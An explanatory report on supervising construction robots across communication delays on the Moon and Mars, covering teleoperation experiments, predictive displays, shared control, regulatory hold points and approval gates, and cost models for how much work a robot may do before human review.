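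Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether the pattern also held for an arm with joints like a human one. Black used videotape to delay the picture by 3.5 seconds. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in line with the number of waits, and the delay added the most time during final positioning, which required the most precision.

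In Black's preliminary trials, long and complicated tasks with delay tired the operators, so the main experiment used short tasks. Excavator work goes on for hours, and three people doing short tasks can't show how long an operator could keep alternating between moving and waiting before making mistakes.

### Giving orders instead of steering

Nobody can shorten the delay to the Moon by much, but engineers can reduce how often the operator has to wait. Supervisory control originated in a 1967 IEEE Spectrum article, in which Ferrell and Sheridan proposed letting the operator give an order, such as to fetch an object, which a computer at the far end would carry out. The operator would then wait once instead of many times.

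Mantran, a programming language developed at MIT, combined a movement with the condition that ended it, so that the computer could detect when a step was finished. A command might move the hand left until it touched something, then select the next step according to which side had made contact. The machine could do this without waiting for the operator.

The operator's main contribution was to divide up the work. Ferrell and Sheridan describe a gripper that has to move block A without hitting block B. If each block and the gripper can be in 100 places, and the gripper can be open or closed, a computer planning the whole task has to search two million combinations. If a person first tells it to move B out of the way and then to move A, each step involves only 20,000. Computers are far faster now, but a person who knows the purpose of the work can still keep a machine from searching many useless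 plans.

The table applies the formula for waiting to an invented task. In this example, the machine takes 90 seconds, compared with 60 for a skilled person, but needs only three orders.

| Round-trip delay | Direct control, 20 waits | Supervisory control, 3 waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 1 second | 84 seconds | 94 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 124 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 264 seconds | 121 seconds |
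| 40 minutes | 13.4 hours | 2.0 hours |

With these figures, direct control is faster up to a delay of about 1.6 seconds. Ferrell and Sheridan sketched the same pattern, without measurements, in which the fastest arrangement leaves more decisions to the machine as the delay grows. They still expected a small amount of supervision to remain useful. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, built a system with three increasingly automatic levels and found that supervisory control helped with and without a three-second delay.

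Automation did not always help right away. IEEE Spectrum also describes a simulation in which operators moved a block from one hole to another and could leave parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole, to automatic routines. At first, they used as many commands as before and did worse on the part they still controlled by hand, because they used the help to make the job easier instead of improving their score. Eventually, they needed fewer commands. When a routine was unreliable, they often called up the display to check that the system was still working, and each check would add another wait over a slow link.

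In a later review of research needs for space robots, Sheridan noted another advantage of supervisory control, unrelated to waiting. A machine that reacts by itself can avoid a collision or keep hold of a slipping object sooner than a distant person can.

### Digging on a simulated Moon

The Moon is the nearest place where builders would always face a delay of several seconds. Dinc and colleagues, who are developing a system for assembling a lunar base remotely from Earth, point to NASA's recent Ignition initiative as a sign of the lunar south pole's importance. They describe the pole as a priority site for using local materials, and see remote assembly as a way to build and maintain permanent infrastructure there.

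NASA's framework for construction on the lunar surface includes excavators and bulldozers for moving large amounts of regolith, the fine soil that covers most of the Moon, according to *Exploratory study on time-delayed excavator teleoperation in virtual lunar construction simulation* (Seo, Gupta and Ham, 2024). The paper lists structures these machines would prepare the ground for, such as landing pads, roads, communication towers and protective habitats. These lists of machines and structures don't specify who would control the work, or from where. Nobody has yet built a habitat on the Moon, so the evidence on control comes from simulations and test sites on Earth.

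Seo and colleagues tested direct control of an excavator with 36 people at a Texas university, most of them studying construction. They trained the participants on a virtual excavator modelled on a NASA design. Participants wore headsets and used two joysticks to lift two rocks into a truck, and had ten minutes for each attempt. Everyone worked first without delay. They then worked with a constant three-second delay and with a delay that changed every second between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, and the order of these two varied.

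Without delay, all 36 people moved both rocks, in an average of 3 minutes 45 seconds. With the constant delay, only 12 did, and the average time rose to 9 minutes 20 seconds. That average understates the effect of the delay because it counts everyone who ran out of time as taking ten minutes. With the changing delay, nine people finished, which was not significantly fewer than with the constant delay.

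Seo and colleagues report success rates of 54% and 47% for the two delays, well above the share of people who finished. The 54% matches the share of rocks moved with the constant delay. Twelve people moved both rocks, 15 moved one and nine moved none, for a total of 39 out of 72 rocks. For a lunar project, it may be more useful to know that two-thirds of the operators failed to complete a simple job in the time allowed.

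People lost most of the time to waiting. While picking up a rock, they waited an average of 4.0 seconds between joystick inputs with the delay, compared with 1.4 seconds without it. The number of inputs did not change significantly. People failed mainly because they dropped a rock while picking it up or tipping it out, when the work needed the most precision, as in Black's experiment.

Skill made a difference. The 12 participants who succeeded with the delay had been faster without it, averaging 186 seconds compared with 287 for those who later moved no rocks, and had hit other objects less often. Experienced excavator operators might therefore do better than students, but real conditions could be harder, since the virtual excavator never had to drive and the simulation left out lunar gravity.

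The experiment tested how well people work with delay, but not how well they respond to danger. The simulation delayed each command but showed the scene live. For a rock that stays still, this has much the same effect as delaying the picture. But if a rover had driven under the bucket, a participant would have seen it immediately, while an operator on Earth would have seen it only after a delay.

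*Identifying and Understanding Eye Movement Patterns during Teleoperated Lunar Construction Tasks*, a later study under the same research grant, analysed where operators look as the delay and the task vary. It extends the earlier work but does not retest completion times.

### Showing the operator where the machine will be

A predictive display lets operators see the likely result of a command before the delayed picture arrives. A computer on Earth uses the commands to calculate where the machine should go and draws the result over the video. Sheridan describes displays that draw the arm as a stick figure, which let operators make a longer movement with confidence and avoid several waits.

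In *Every Move You Make*, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026) tested whether operators benefit most from knowing when a command will take effect, where it will send the machine, or how far the machine could stray. They asked 24 people with no experience of remote robots to drive a simulated rover over lunar terrain, with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds and a limit of five minutes. Everyone drove once with delayed video alone and once with each of three additions: a timeline that showed each command travelling to the rover, the predicted path drawn on the ground, and that path surrounded by a cone covering the worst errors that rough ground and wheel slip might cause.

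| Display | Average time | Reached the target | Average number of long pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video only | 199 seconds | 22 of 24 | 7.8 |
| Timeline of commands | 204 seconds | 20 of 24 | 12.1 |
| Predicted path | 138 seconds | 24 of 24 | 3.7 |
| Path with worst-case cone | 185 seconds | 22 of 24 | 6.7 |

Only the predicted path made people significantly faster, cutting the average time by about 30%. It also more than halved the number of pauses that lasted at least as long as the delay, and participants reported less mental effort with it. The timeline showed when the rover would turn, but participants still had to work out where it would end up. The cone made the task feel easier, but it was often too wide to use for steering.

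The rover's movements were easier to predict because the computer had the rover's exact position, the delay never changed, and cliffs and boundaries kept the rover from straying far. Cardinaels and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the predictions separately. An excavator's movements would probably be harder to predict because the soil affects how far the bucket moves.

A predicted path also shows only the machine's own movement. If a vehicle crosses the route after the camera has taken the last available picture, the display will show the path as clear. The prediction lets the operator drive with fewer pauses, but the machine still needs its own way to detect obstacles.

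### A learned skill that a person can correct

In Dinc and colleagues' system, the robot works automatically and an operator on Earth corrects it only when something goes wrong. The robot is a wheeled vehicle with a seven-joint arm, working in an indoor test area covered with basalt and lit to imitate the low sun at the lunar south pole. It picks up an aluminium rail, places it against a model of a lander and presses it into two clips.

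The robot learns each of these four skills from five demonstrations that a person gives by remote control without delay. A statistical model records forces as well as movements, because pressing a rail into a clip also takes the right amount of force. It describes the movement relative to a start and a goal, so the robot can adapt when someone has moved the rail. If something blocks the arm, the target position doesn't keep advancing along the planned path, because that would make the arm push harder and harder.

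On the 760-kilometre link between the operator and the robot, the median round trip took 21 ms, and 95% took no more than 28 ms. Software measured this delay continuously and added enough to make the round trip three seconds. The link lost almost no commands at ordinary rates. It lost about 0.2% at the 500 to 1,000 commands a second that force feedback needs, and 1.3% to 2.1% when the robot also had a weak signal. The test therefore imitated the length of a lunar delay, but not the longer interruptions that a lunar link might have.

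When an automatic skill fails, the operator can control the arm directly and feel the forces on it through a hand controller, but delay makes this feedback unstable. If the arm presses against the lander, the force reaches the operator's hand late and pushes it back, which commands the arm to retreat. By the time the operator feels the contact end and pushes forward again, the arm may have moved well away, and it hits the lander harder the next time. Sheridan concluded that continuous force feedback to the steering hand does not work with a delay, and suggested returning only sudden or large forces for a brief period.

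Dinc and colleagues instead use passivity control, which prevents the communication link from adding energy to the movement. Software at each end tracks the energy entering and leaving the link. If two joules have gone in and 2.5 are about to come out, the software adds enough damping to absorb the extra half joule. This damping changes the force the operator feels on Earth and the speed of the movement commanded at the robot. Passivity control can stop the arm from bouncing, but it doesn't reduce the delay before the operator feels the force.

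The published results are mostly descriptive. Measurement errors of up to 1.6 centimetres mattered when fitting the rail, so the robot used its camera to correct its aim near the target. Operators had to move slowly to avoid failing or damaging something, and found it tiring to piece together the scene from several camera windows. Longer delays made the tasks harder to complete. Software meant to mark rocks and craters missed several.

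Dinc and colleagues give no success rates or completion times, so readers can't tell how often the robot needed help or whether the combination beat direct control. They have not yet tested their three-dimensional display against an ordinary screen with operators. The operator can preview a skill in that display and move its start or goal before the robot acts, but they have yet to link the preview to the reconstructed remote scene. Such a preview could be especially valuable with a long delay, because the operator can take as long as necessary while the robot stands still.

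### Why a takeover acts on an old picture

An operator in this system can also correct a skill while it is running. This is shared autonomy, in which the machine's movement combines its own plan with a person's commands. Dinc and colleagues blend the two speeds:

v = (1 − α)v_robot + αv_operator

Here α is the operator's share of the control, from 0 to 1. It rises as the operator moves the hand controller faster, and a filter smooths the change so that the arm doesn't jerk. If the skill is moving the arm right at 4 centimetres per second and the operator commands the same speed to the left, an α of 0.75 moves the arm left at 2 centimetres per second.

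Suppose the arm is moving at 2 centimetres per second when the rail slips. The picture takes 1.5 seconds to reach Earth, the operator takes a second to react, and the correction takes another 1.5 seconds to return. By then the arm has moved 8 centimetres since the slip. The newest picture the operator had when sending the correction is three seconds old, and the arm has moved 6 centimetres since it was taken. A push to the left that would have fixed the problem at the time of that picture may now force the rail against the lander.

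Blending also works poorly with moving and waiting. When the operator's hand stops, α falls and the skill takes over again, so an operator who makes a correction and pauses to see the result returns control to the skill they were correcting. Direct teleoperation, which Dinc and colleagues provide for skills that have failed, avoids this problem because the skill is no longer running.

Any takeover would be safer if the first command made the arm hold still. The operator could then wait for a picture taken after the arm had stopped. That picture would stay accurate while nothing moved, so the operator could take time over the next movement. This adds at least one round trip of delay, but on the Moon that short wait is worth accepting to avoid a bent rail. Even better, the robot could stop when it measures an unexpected force and then alert the operator that it needs help. Dinc and colleagues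 mention detecting such anomalies as a possible extension.

A blended system also needs clear rules about which commands take priority. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out such rules for a two-armed robot that drills, places brackets and drives screws in a laboratory model of façade work. An emergency stop overrides everything. Limits on force and working area come next and can override the operator, who can override the automatic skill. This order would suit a delayed link, because a force limit at the robot acts at once, even when the operator is pushing in response to an outdated image.

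In Chen and colleagues' tests, the robot did best by itself when everything was well calibrated. Shared control recovered better from disturbances that the automatic program could not correct, and it demanded less of operators than full remote control. This result supports saving human corrections for unexpected problems, but the laboratory tests can't show how much of the benefit would remain with a delay of several seconds.

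### Checking a Mars plan before sending it

With a 40-minute round trip, the 20 waits in the earlier example would take more than 13 hours, so correcting movements one at a time is impractical on Mars. Operators instead send a command sequence, a list of instructions that the machine carries out by itself, and do most of their checking before sending it.

NASA tested a new way of preparing such a sequence in December 2025. On 8 and 10 December, its Perseverance rover made the first drives on another world along routes that an AI model had planned. Human planners normally choose the waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, but for these drives NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, a model made by Anthropic.

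According to Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain*, the laboratory gave Claude a large amount of data from earlier in the mission. The model studied images taken from orbit, joined segments of about ten metres into a route, reviewed and edited the waypoints, and translated the plan into the rover's command language. Before sending the commands, engineers tested them on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, according to Particle.news' *NASA Publishes Details After Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*. The drives covered 210 and 246 metres.

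The second drive lasted two and a half hours, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), which works out to an average of about 2.7 centimetres per second. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the signal travel time as about 20 minutes. At that speed, the rover would cover about 33 metres before a picture of a problem reached Earth, and another 33 before a command could return.

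The AI took over drafting the route, but engineers still decided whether to send it. Their test on a virtual rover was an important addition to the model's own review, because a model that has mistaken sand for firm ground may repeat the mistake when it checks the route. The virtual rover can reveal a command that the real rover can't carry out, but not soft ground missing from the terrain data. Two successful drives show that the method can work but are too few to establish how often it would fail.

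A construction team could test a building sequence in the same way, using a simulation to check whether the arm can reach every part of a wall, whether it would hit what is already built, and whether the material and battery would last. Sheridan proposed a general version, in which an operator tries out commands on a simulator and sends them only when satisfied with the result. The simulation doesn't have to run at the speed of the work, so the team can examine the riskiest minute of a day's sequence for as long as it likes.

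### What the robot has to handle alone

Checking a sequence in advance can't guarantee that the site will match the simulation. The robot also needs onboard fault responses, which are actions it takes by itself when a measurement goes outside a set limit. For a robot printing a wall on Mars, part of a sequence might look like this, with example limits:

| Step | Condition for continuing | Response if the condition fails |
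|---|---|---|
| Drive to the wall | Wheels slip by less than 20% | Stop, hold the brakes and send pictures |
| Start the material flowing | Pressure stays within its normal range | Close the valve, clear the nozzle once, then wait |
| Print two metres | Layer height is within 5 millimetres of the plan | Stop printing, raise the nozzle and measure again |
| Finish the layer | Enough power remains to protect the equipment overnight | Clean the nozzle and enter a low-power state |

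These checks can prevent far more damage than a command from Earth can. A robot that measures the layer every two metres lays about two metres of defective wall before stopping, instead of the 240 metres it would lay while waiting for a correction. People still decide what counts as a defect and how the robot should respond, but they have to do so before the defect appears.

Like short heartbeat timeouts, strict fault limits cause needless halts, and on Mars each halt could take an hour to resolve. Letting the robot retry would avoid some of these delays, but repeated attempts can make a problem worse. Wheels that keep turning in loose soil dig themselves in, and a pump that keeps pushing against a blocked nozzle may burst a hose. The sequence should therefore limit the number of attempts and specify what the robot must do if the last one fails.

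As with a crane or a concrete pour on Earth, stopping may not be enough to reach a safe state. The robot may also need to clear its nozzle before the material hardens inside, or fold its arm away before it loses power for the night.

Onboard responses protect only against faults that the robot can measure. If its height sensor is wrong by two centimetres, every layer may pass the robot's checks while the wall drifts from the design. A person might notice the error in photographs, but by then the robot could have built for hours. The amount of work at risk depends on how much the robot is allowed to build before someone examines the result.

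## Where should robots have to wait for human approval?

A contractor can limit how much faulty work a robot builds by choosing where to put phase gates, the points where the robot must wait for a person's approval. A gate is most useful just before a step that hides earlier work or is expensive to undo, and elsewhere it may only leave machines idle.

### Four checks on one foundation

Suppose robots dig a foundation pit, place steel bars in it and pump in concrete. Before the steel goes in, an engineer has to examine the soil at the bottom, because it will carry the building and the concrete will cover it. This is a hold point, the type of phase gate used in construction quality control. Work stops there until someone has done the inspection and given a written release.

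Just before the pour, the site manager checks that the spare pump works, that no heavy rain is coming and that enough concrete is on its way. This is a go/no-go decision about whether conditions are good enough to start now, and the answer may be out of date within an hour.

Concrete sampling during the pour is a witness point. The contractor tells the client's inspector when a technician will take the samples for testing, and the inspector may come to watch. If the inspector stays away, the pour continues.

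Weeks later, the owner and the engineers examine the strength results, the cost so far and the plans for the building's frame. This is a milestone review, a scheduled examination that helps the owner decide whether to continue, change or end the project but doesn't release any work by itself.

| Check | Question on the foundation job | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hold point | Is the soil in the pit firm enough? | Work waits |
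| Go/no-go decision | Are conditions good enough to pour now? | The pour doesn't start |
| Witness point | Does the inspector want to watch the sampling? | Work continues |
| Milestone review | Should the project go on to the frame? | The owner can't make an informed decision |

A robot stops at a hold point until it receives an approval message, whereas at a witness point it waits only until a set time. A single software setting, such as continuing at noon if there is no reply, turns a hold point into a witness point without changing the written inspection plan. Whoever approves the plan should therefore check the software settings too.

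### Gates in existing rules

American contractors may not put up a steel frame until they have written notice that the concrete below is strong enough (OSHA, *Site layout, site-specific erection plan and construction sequence*, 29 CFR 1926.752). The concrete must have reached either 75% of its intended minimum design strength or enough strength to support the loads during erection. Its strength must be measured by a standard test of field-cured samples, which harden on site in conditions similar to the foundation's.

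Under the rule, the controlling contractor must make sure the steel erector gets the notice, and the erector must not start without it, so neither can skip the test alone. The gate also suits remote work because an engineer can judge a strength result from anywhere, though somebody still has to make and crush the samples.

Nuclear construction has a broader rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* (Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50) covers mandatory hold points, where a representative of the licence applicant or holder must witness or inspect the work. Work "shall not proceed" past a hold point without that representative's consent. Appendix B doesn't specify where hold points belong, but if a project needs them, its documents must show each one.

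Other parts of Appendix B make hold points harder to bypass. People may not inspect their own work, and those responsible for quality need enough independence from cost and schedule. Stamps, tags or other markings must show which items have passed. If inspecting the finished item is impossible or disadvantageous, the company must monitor the methods, equipment and people that produce it. If either inspection or monitoring alone gives too little control, the company must do both. This suits robots well because a roller, for example, can record every pass over a layer that will soon be covered, and an engineer can compare that record with a few direct tests.

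In July, the NRC (2026) proposed letting licensees choose a newer quality-assurance framework. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), it would be an alternative to Appendix B, with performance-based criteria and requirements that vary between parts of a plant. Neither account mentions hold points.

England applies gates to whole buildings. Its Building Safety Regulator controls work on higher-risk buildings, which are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes, a hospital or a care home. The system is a response to the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Its three gateways come at planning, before construction and at completion. Building Safety Regulator (2023) calls gateway 2 a "hold point", and UK Government's *Building control regime for higher-risk buildings (gateways 2 and 3)* calls gateway 3 a "stop/go point". It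 is a crime to build without the second approval or to move residents into a new building without the third.

The regulator can also set smaller gates within the construction phase. Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, the regulator can, with the applicant's written consent, approve a project on condition that work stops at a specified point until it has approved a specified document. The approval must list each point and its documents. The regulator can also require the client to report when work reaches a certain point, or to leave certain work uncovered for a set period. A requirement to leave work uncovered is similar to a witness point, because the client may cover the work when the period ends even if no inspector has come.

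Developers can also seek approval one stage at a time. Guidance from December 2025 extends this option to single towers that the regulator classes as "non-complex", according to Wedlake Bell's *Staged HRB building control approvals* (2026). The regulator assesses each stage separately, so a crew could be digging while engineers finish the drawings for the upper floors.

NASA (2013) separates reviewing the evidence from making the decision on its own missions. After one or more reviews, an official called the Decision Authority decides at a key decision point whether a project is ready for its next phase. According to NASA handbook text, an approval can carry conditions that the project must meet within an agreed time, and a project that fails may be allowed to go "back to the drawing board". Conditional approval is riskier for a robot than for a space programme, because the robot may have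 buried the problem before the condition falls due. The English version is safer because it ties each condition to a place where work stops.

### What an approval has to specify

A gate needs agreed evidence, a named decision-maker, a clear description of the approved work, an expiry time and a rule for what happens if no one answers.

The evidence for the foundation pit might be a three-dimensional scan, the water level and load tests at several places, each with its time and location. The engineer should choose the test places after the robot has finished digging, so that the robot's program can't favour the firmest spots. The Building Safety Regulator's *Gateway Three* lists common problems in England, including drawings that didn't match the finished building and safety systems that passed their tests separately but failed when they ran together. A robot's evidence should therefore come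 from the work as built, and parts that depend on each other should be tested together.

The decision-maker should be a named person with a named deputy. Under NASA's project rules (NASA, 2024), the official who approves the start of implementation also commits to the cost plan. This gives the official a reason to read the evidence carefully, but it could make it harder to admit later that the project should stop. On a building site, it is better to choose someone who isn't responsible for the schedule, as with restarts.

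An approval should cover one area and one version of the design. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval for higher-risk buildings* explains that a major change to an approved project stops work on the affected part until the regulator approves the change. Software can enforce the same rule. The release message can carry a code calculated from the design file, and any change to the file changes the code. Before work starts, the robot's controller recalculates the code and stays idle if the two codes differ. The release also needs a digital signature made with a key that the robot doesn't hold, so that a software fault can't produce an approval.

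In England, approval lapses if the work hasn't reached a defined starting stage within three years. Approval of a foundation pit should lapse much sooner, perhaps after 24 hours or at the first rain, because soil softens when wet. This period should start when the robot collects the evidence. If an engineer takes two hours to review a scan from Mars and signals take 20 minutes each way, the scan is two hours and 40 minutes old when the approval reaches the robot.

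If someone has halted the robot, a person with restart authority has to clear the stop separately, even after approval at a gate.

### When nobody answers

A robot that receives no reply to an approval request can't determine why. The reviewer may have found nothing wrong, may be asleep, or may have seen a crack and be phoning a colleague. The request may never have arrived. Some causes of silence also make defects more likely. For example, a storm that knocks out the radio link can also flood the pit.

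Silence should never count as approval. On a project with 50 gates where 2% of requests are lost, treating silence as approval would let the robot pass about one gate unchecked. Long communication delays increase the risk. Suppose a robot on Mars is programmed to continue if it receives no reply within an hour. The request takes 20 minutes to reach Earth and a refusal takes 20 minutes to return, which leaves the engineer 20 minutes to find the problem. If the engineer took 30 minutes, the refusal would arrive ten minutes after the robot had started.

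English law takes the same approach. The regulator has 12 weeks to decide an application for a new higher-risk building, unless the applicant agrees to a longer period. If it misses that deadline, the applicant has six weeks to ask the responsible minister, the Secretary of State, to decide instead. The minister has no deadline, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Non-determination applications for higher-risk buildings procedures*. If the applicant doesn't ask and the regulator still hasn't decided, the 2023 regulations treat the application as rejected.

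The regulator's silence helps the client in only one narrow case. When a client reports that approved work has reached the stage that counts as commencement, the report is treated as accepted unless the regulator rejects it within four weeks. This only settles whether the client has met the three-year deadline, since the regulator has already approved the work itself.

Waiting for approval can also do harm. In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the median approval for a new building or conversion took 20 weeks, and the median decision on an internal refurbishment took 30, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). At their worst, approvals took 43 weeks nationally and 48 in London, according to Freeths' *Gateway 2 in 2026* (2026). A contractor with idle robots pays for them throughout the wait. Even a short delay can ruin a pour, because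 concrete keeps setting while the robot waits for an engineer. A contractor who has lost a good pour this way could reasonably ask why a robot that has found nothing wrong should not carry on.

Contractors can avoid much of this harm by placing gates where waiting is safe. For a concrete pour, the gate should come before mixing starts, and the approval should cover the work up to the next level where the designer allows a joint. A gate halfway through the pour would force a choice between continuing without approval and ruining the foundation. If a task has no stable stopping point, as when a crew has to close a sea wall between two tides, the approval has to cover the whole task.

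People can also decide in advance what the robot should do if no reply comes. If no one has answered by two o'clock, for example, the robot might cover the pit, keep the pumps running and move to another approved trench. This protects the work without treating silence as consent, because a person has already approved those actions.

English law has an exception of this kind for urgent work. A client may start emergency repairs to an existing higher-risk building without approval if people are at risk and there is no time to apply. The client must notify the regulator by the end of the next working day and apply for a certificate afterwards. Under the regulator's guidance, clients cannot use the exception for problems caused by poor planning.

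### When a gate is worth the wait

A contractor can estimate whether a gate saves more money than it costs. Let p be the chance that the work has a defect and d the chance that the review finds it. Repairing the defect at the gate costs C_early, repairing it after later work has covered it costs C_late, and waiting for the review costs W.

Without the gate, the expected cost of defects is p × C_late, assuming that every defect comes to light in the end. With the gate, the review catches a share d of the defects early and misses the rest, so the expected cost is

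W + p × [d × C_early + (1 − d) × C_late]

The gate is cheaper when

p × d × (C_late − C_early) > W

Suppose there is a 3% chance that the soil under the foundation is too soft. Digging it out now costs $20,000, and strengthening the finished foundation would cost $400,000, so finding the problem early saves $380,000. Waiting at the gate for a review costs $5,000. If the review finds 80% of soft spots, the gate has an expected benefit of 0.03 × 0.8 × $380,000, or $9,120, and is worthwhile. If it finds only 40%, the expected benefit is $4,560, which is $440 less than the cost of waiting. The gate breaks even when the review finds about 44% of soft spots.

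So a gate that saves more than it costs when an engineer inspects from the pit may not do so when the same engineer has only poor photographs. The contractor could keep the gate and add load tests, which would be worth up to $4,560 if they raised d from 40% to 80%.

By the same formula, the gate should come just before the steel goes in, because soft soil costs about the same to fix at any time before then and much more afterwards. For a small job, C_late may be little more than C_early, which makes a long wait hard to justify. The British government has been considering this problem. Nearly all building work in an existing higher-risk building needs gateway approval first, as UK Government's *Improving proportionality and building safety outcomes in building control* explains, and internal refurbishments made up 54% of recent gateway 2 decisions. According to BCLP's *Improving the Building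 Control Process for Category A and B Work* (2026), a consultation that closed in May asked whether some of these jobs need less paperwork and whether some small works should eventually leave the system.

The formula's most serious omission is danger to life. Where a defect could kill, a gate should be compulsory whatever the formula gives, as it is for steel on new concrete, and a weak review is a reason to find better evidence. Including deaths as another cost could change the formula's result. If a missed soft spot had a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing someone, and the contractor counted a death as a $10 million loss, the weaker review would gain another $1,200 and become worthwhile. But the contractor would still be the one saving money, while the risk would fall on someone who had no say in the $10 million figure.

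The formula also leaves out the cost of reviewers rejecting good work. If they rejected 2% of good pits at a cost of $20,000 each time, the gate would cost about $390 more. That is a small amount here, but it could change the decision in a closer case.

Gates can also change p, because builders who expect an inspection may take more care, which lowers it, or leave mistakes for the inspector to find, which raises it. The English regulator approved 32% of applications to remedy defects in existing buildings in November 2025 and 93% in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. Applicants may have learned to prepare better, or the regulator may have become easier to satisfy, but the approval rate doesn't show which. No one can yet judge the system by its finished buildings, because no new building that passed gateway 2 has reached its final assessment at gateway 3.

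Finally, p and d are guesses on a new kind of project. A contractor who has never used a particular robot should start with more gates than the formula supports and remove some as results come in.

### How much work to approve at once

Pre-authorised work is what a robot may do before it needs another human approval. Two of the Japanese jobs that MLIT describes differed greatly in how much they allowed. On the road embankment, the crew confirmed the roller's satellite position and started it, and the roller then compacted a whole area before moving to the next. On the Komatsu beach, the operator had to start every trip of the self-driving dump truck.

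A higher limit means fewer pauses but more work to redo after a fault. Suppose a robot is sealing joints and its nozzle sometimes becomes partly blocked, which spoils everything it does until the next check. If faults begin r times per metre on average and a person checks every n metres, each fault spoils about n/2 metres. With a cost of c to redo each metre and W for each pause, the total cost per metre is

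W/n + r × c × n/2

This is lowest when

n = √(2W/(r × c))

With one fault per 1,000 metres, $100 to redo a metre and $500 for a ten-minute pause, the best limit on unchecked work is 100 metres. If the same robot were on Mars, a 40-minute signal round trip would make each pause last 50 minutes and cost $2,500, and the best limit would be about 224 metres. That delay is 2,400 times as long as a one-second delay, but the limit only slightly more than doubles, partly because the reviewer needs ten minutes in either case. The calculation assumes that faults are rare and that each check finds them all, so the limit would need to be reconsidered if checks were less reliable.

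When a robot can easily undo its work, it can keep working while a person checks the last batch, but only up to a set distance beyond the last approved piece. If no approval comes, it stops there.

### A landing pad from survey to handover

Suppose robots must build a landing pad 20 metres square with nobody on site. They survey the ground, dig out the loose soil, compact three layers of crushed rock and lay 1,600 square blocks. Then they seal the 1,560 metres of joints with a paste that hardens, and test the pad under load. The pad might be at a polar research station, where a signal takes one second to make the round trip by satellite, or on Mars, where it takes 40 minutes. All the figures in this example are invented.

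| Step | Can the robots undo it? | What a person must approve | Limit with a one-second delay | Limit with a 40-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Yes | Location and design, before digging | Whole site | Whole site |
| Digging | Partly, as refilled soil is looser | Exposed ground, before filling | Whole pit, to the approved depth | Whole pit, to the approved depth |
| Rock layers | Only by digging them out | Each layer, before covering it | One layer | One layer |
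| Laying blocks | Yes | Levels and gaps, before sealing | 15 blocks past the last approved one | 35 blocks past the last approved one |
| Sealing joints | No | Each batch, before the next | 100 metres | 220 metres |
| Load test | Yes, unless a block breaks | Finished pad, before any landing | Whole test | Whole test |

Apart from the checks on batches of blocks and joints, the pad has seven hold points, including one for each rock layer. If each review takes two hours, the robots wait 14 hours with the one-second delay. On Mars they wait four hours and 40 minutes longer, which is little in a project that lasts weeks. Signal delay alone is therefore a poor reason to remove a hold point. Questions add more delay, because each request for another photograph from Mars takes at least 40 minutes, or several hours if a relay spacecraft has just passed. The engineers should agree on a full list of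 views and measurements beforehand, and the robot should send everything at once.

The limits for digging and the rock layers are the same in both places. A layer takes about a day to compact, so an extra 40 minutes hardly matters, and a mistake becomes expensive to fix as soon as the next layer goes on. During these steps the robots rely on onboard limits. For example, the digger stops if it meets a cavity and can't go below the approved depth.

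The moving limit applies to laying the blocks. A robot lays a block every two minutes and sends a scan after every ten blocks, and a person needs ten minutes to check each scan. At the polar station, where the delay is one second, the robot has laid five more blocks when the approval arrives, so a limit of 15 unapproved blocks lets it work without pausing. On Mars it has laid 25 more, so the limit has to be 35. If the reviewer falls asleep just after approving a batch, the robot at the polar station stops within half an hour and the one on Mars within 70 minutes. In the worst case, the Mars robot has to lift 35 loose blocks.

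Sealing is different because the paste can't be removed without damaging the blocks, so a person approves the whole surface first, while correcting a crooked block still takes only minutes. The 220-metre limit on Mars is the calculated 224 metres, rounded down to 11 complete joints. The robots pause 15 times with the one-second delay and seven times on Mars, cleaning the nozzle before each pause.

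The polar station and Mars differ most in the go/no-go decision before sealing, which depends on the temperature, wind and power supply. At the polar station, the supervisor can look at the current readings and start the robot. On Mars, the readings would be at least 40 minutes old when the order to start arrived, so the supervisor should instead approve a period and a range of conditions, such as any time before noon with the surface above a certain temperature. The robot makes the final check and doesn't start if a reading is outside the range. People still set the conditions, but they have to know in advance which readings matter.

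Witness points also lose their purpose on Mars. An engineer can watch the polar load test live and, if a block moves, ask for a second run over it. On Mars, the test may be over before the first pictures arrive, so the project should either make the test result a hold point or accept that nobody will check it in time.

Handover begins with a milestone review of the whole record, from the exposed ground to the load test. The organisation that will land on the pad then decides whether to accept it, because its crew or cargo is at risk and the builder has a reason to declare the job finished. This gate should remain however long the robots have to wait. The approval should lapse after every landing because engine exhaust may loosen blocks, and the robots would have to scan the pad again before the next landing.

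## Can a distant supervisor watch several robots and judge their work?

Remote supervision saves little labour if every robot needs its own supervisor, so contractors want each person to watch several robots. The same people may also have to review finished work at phase gates. Both jobs depend on limited human attention and on evidence from cameras, sensors and software.

### How many robots can one person handle?

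Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly how long the person needs to deal with it. Fan-out is then

FO = (IE + NT)/IE

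If a robot works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, its fan-out is (3 + 12)/3, or five. Handling five robots would keep the supervisor busy all the time, and it would work only if each robot needed help just as the supervisor finished with the previous one.

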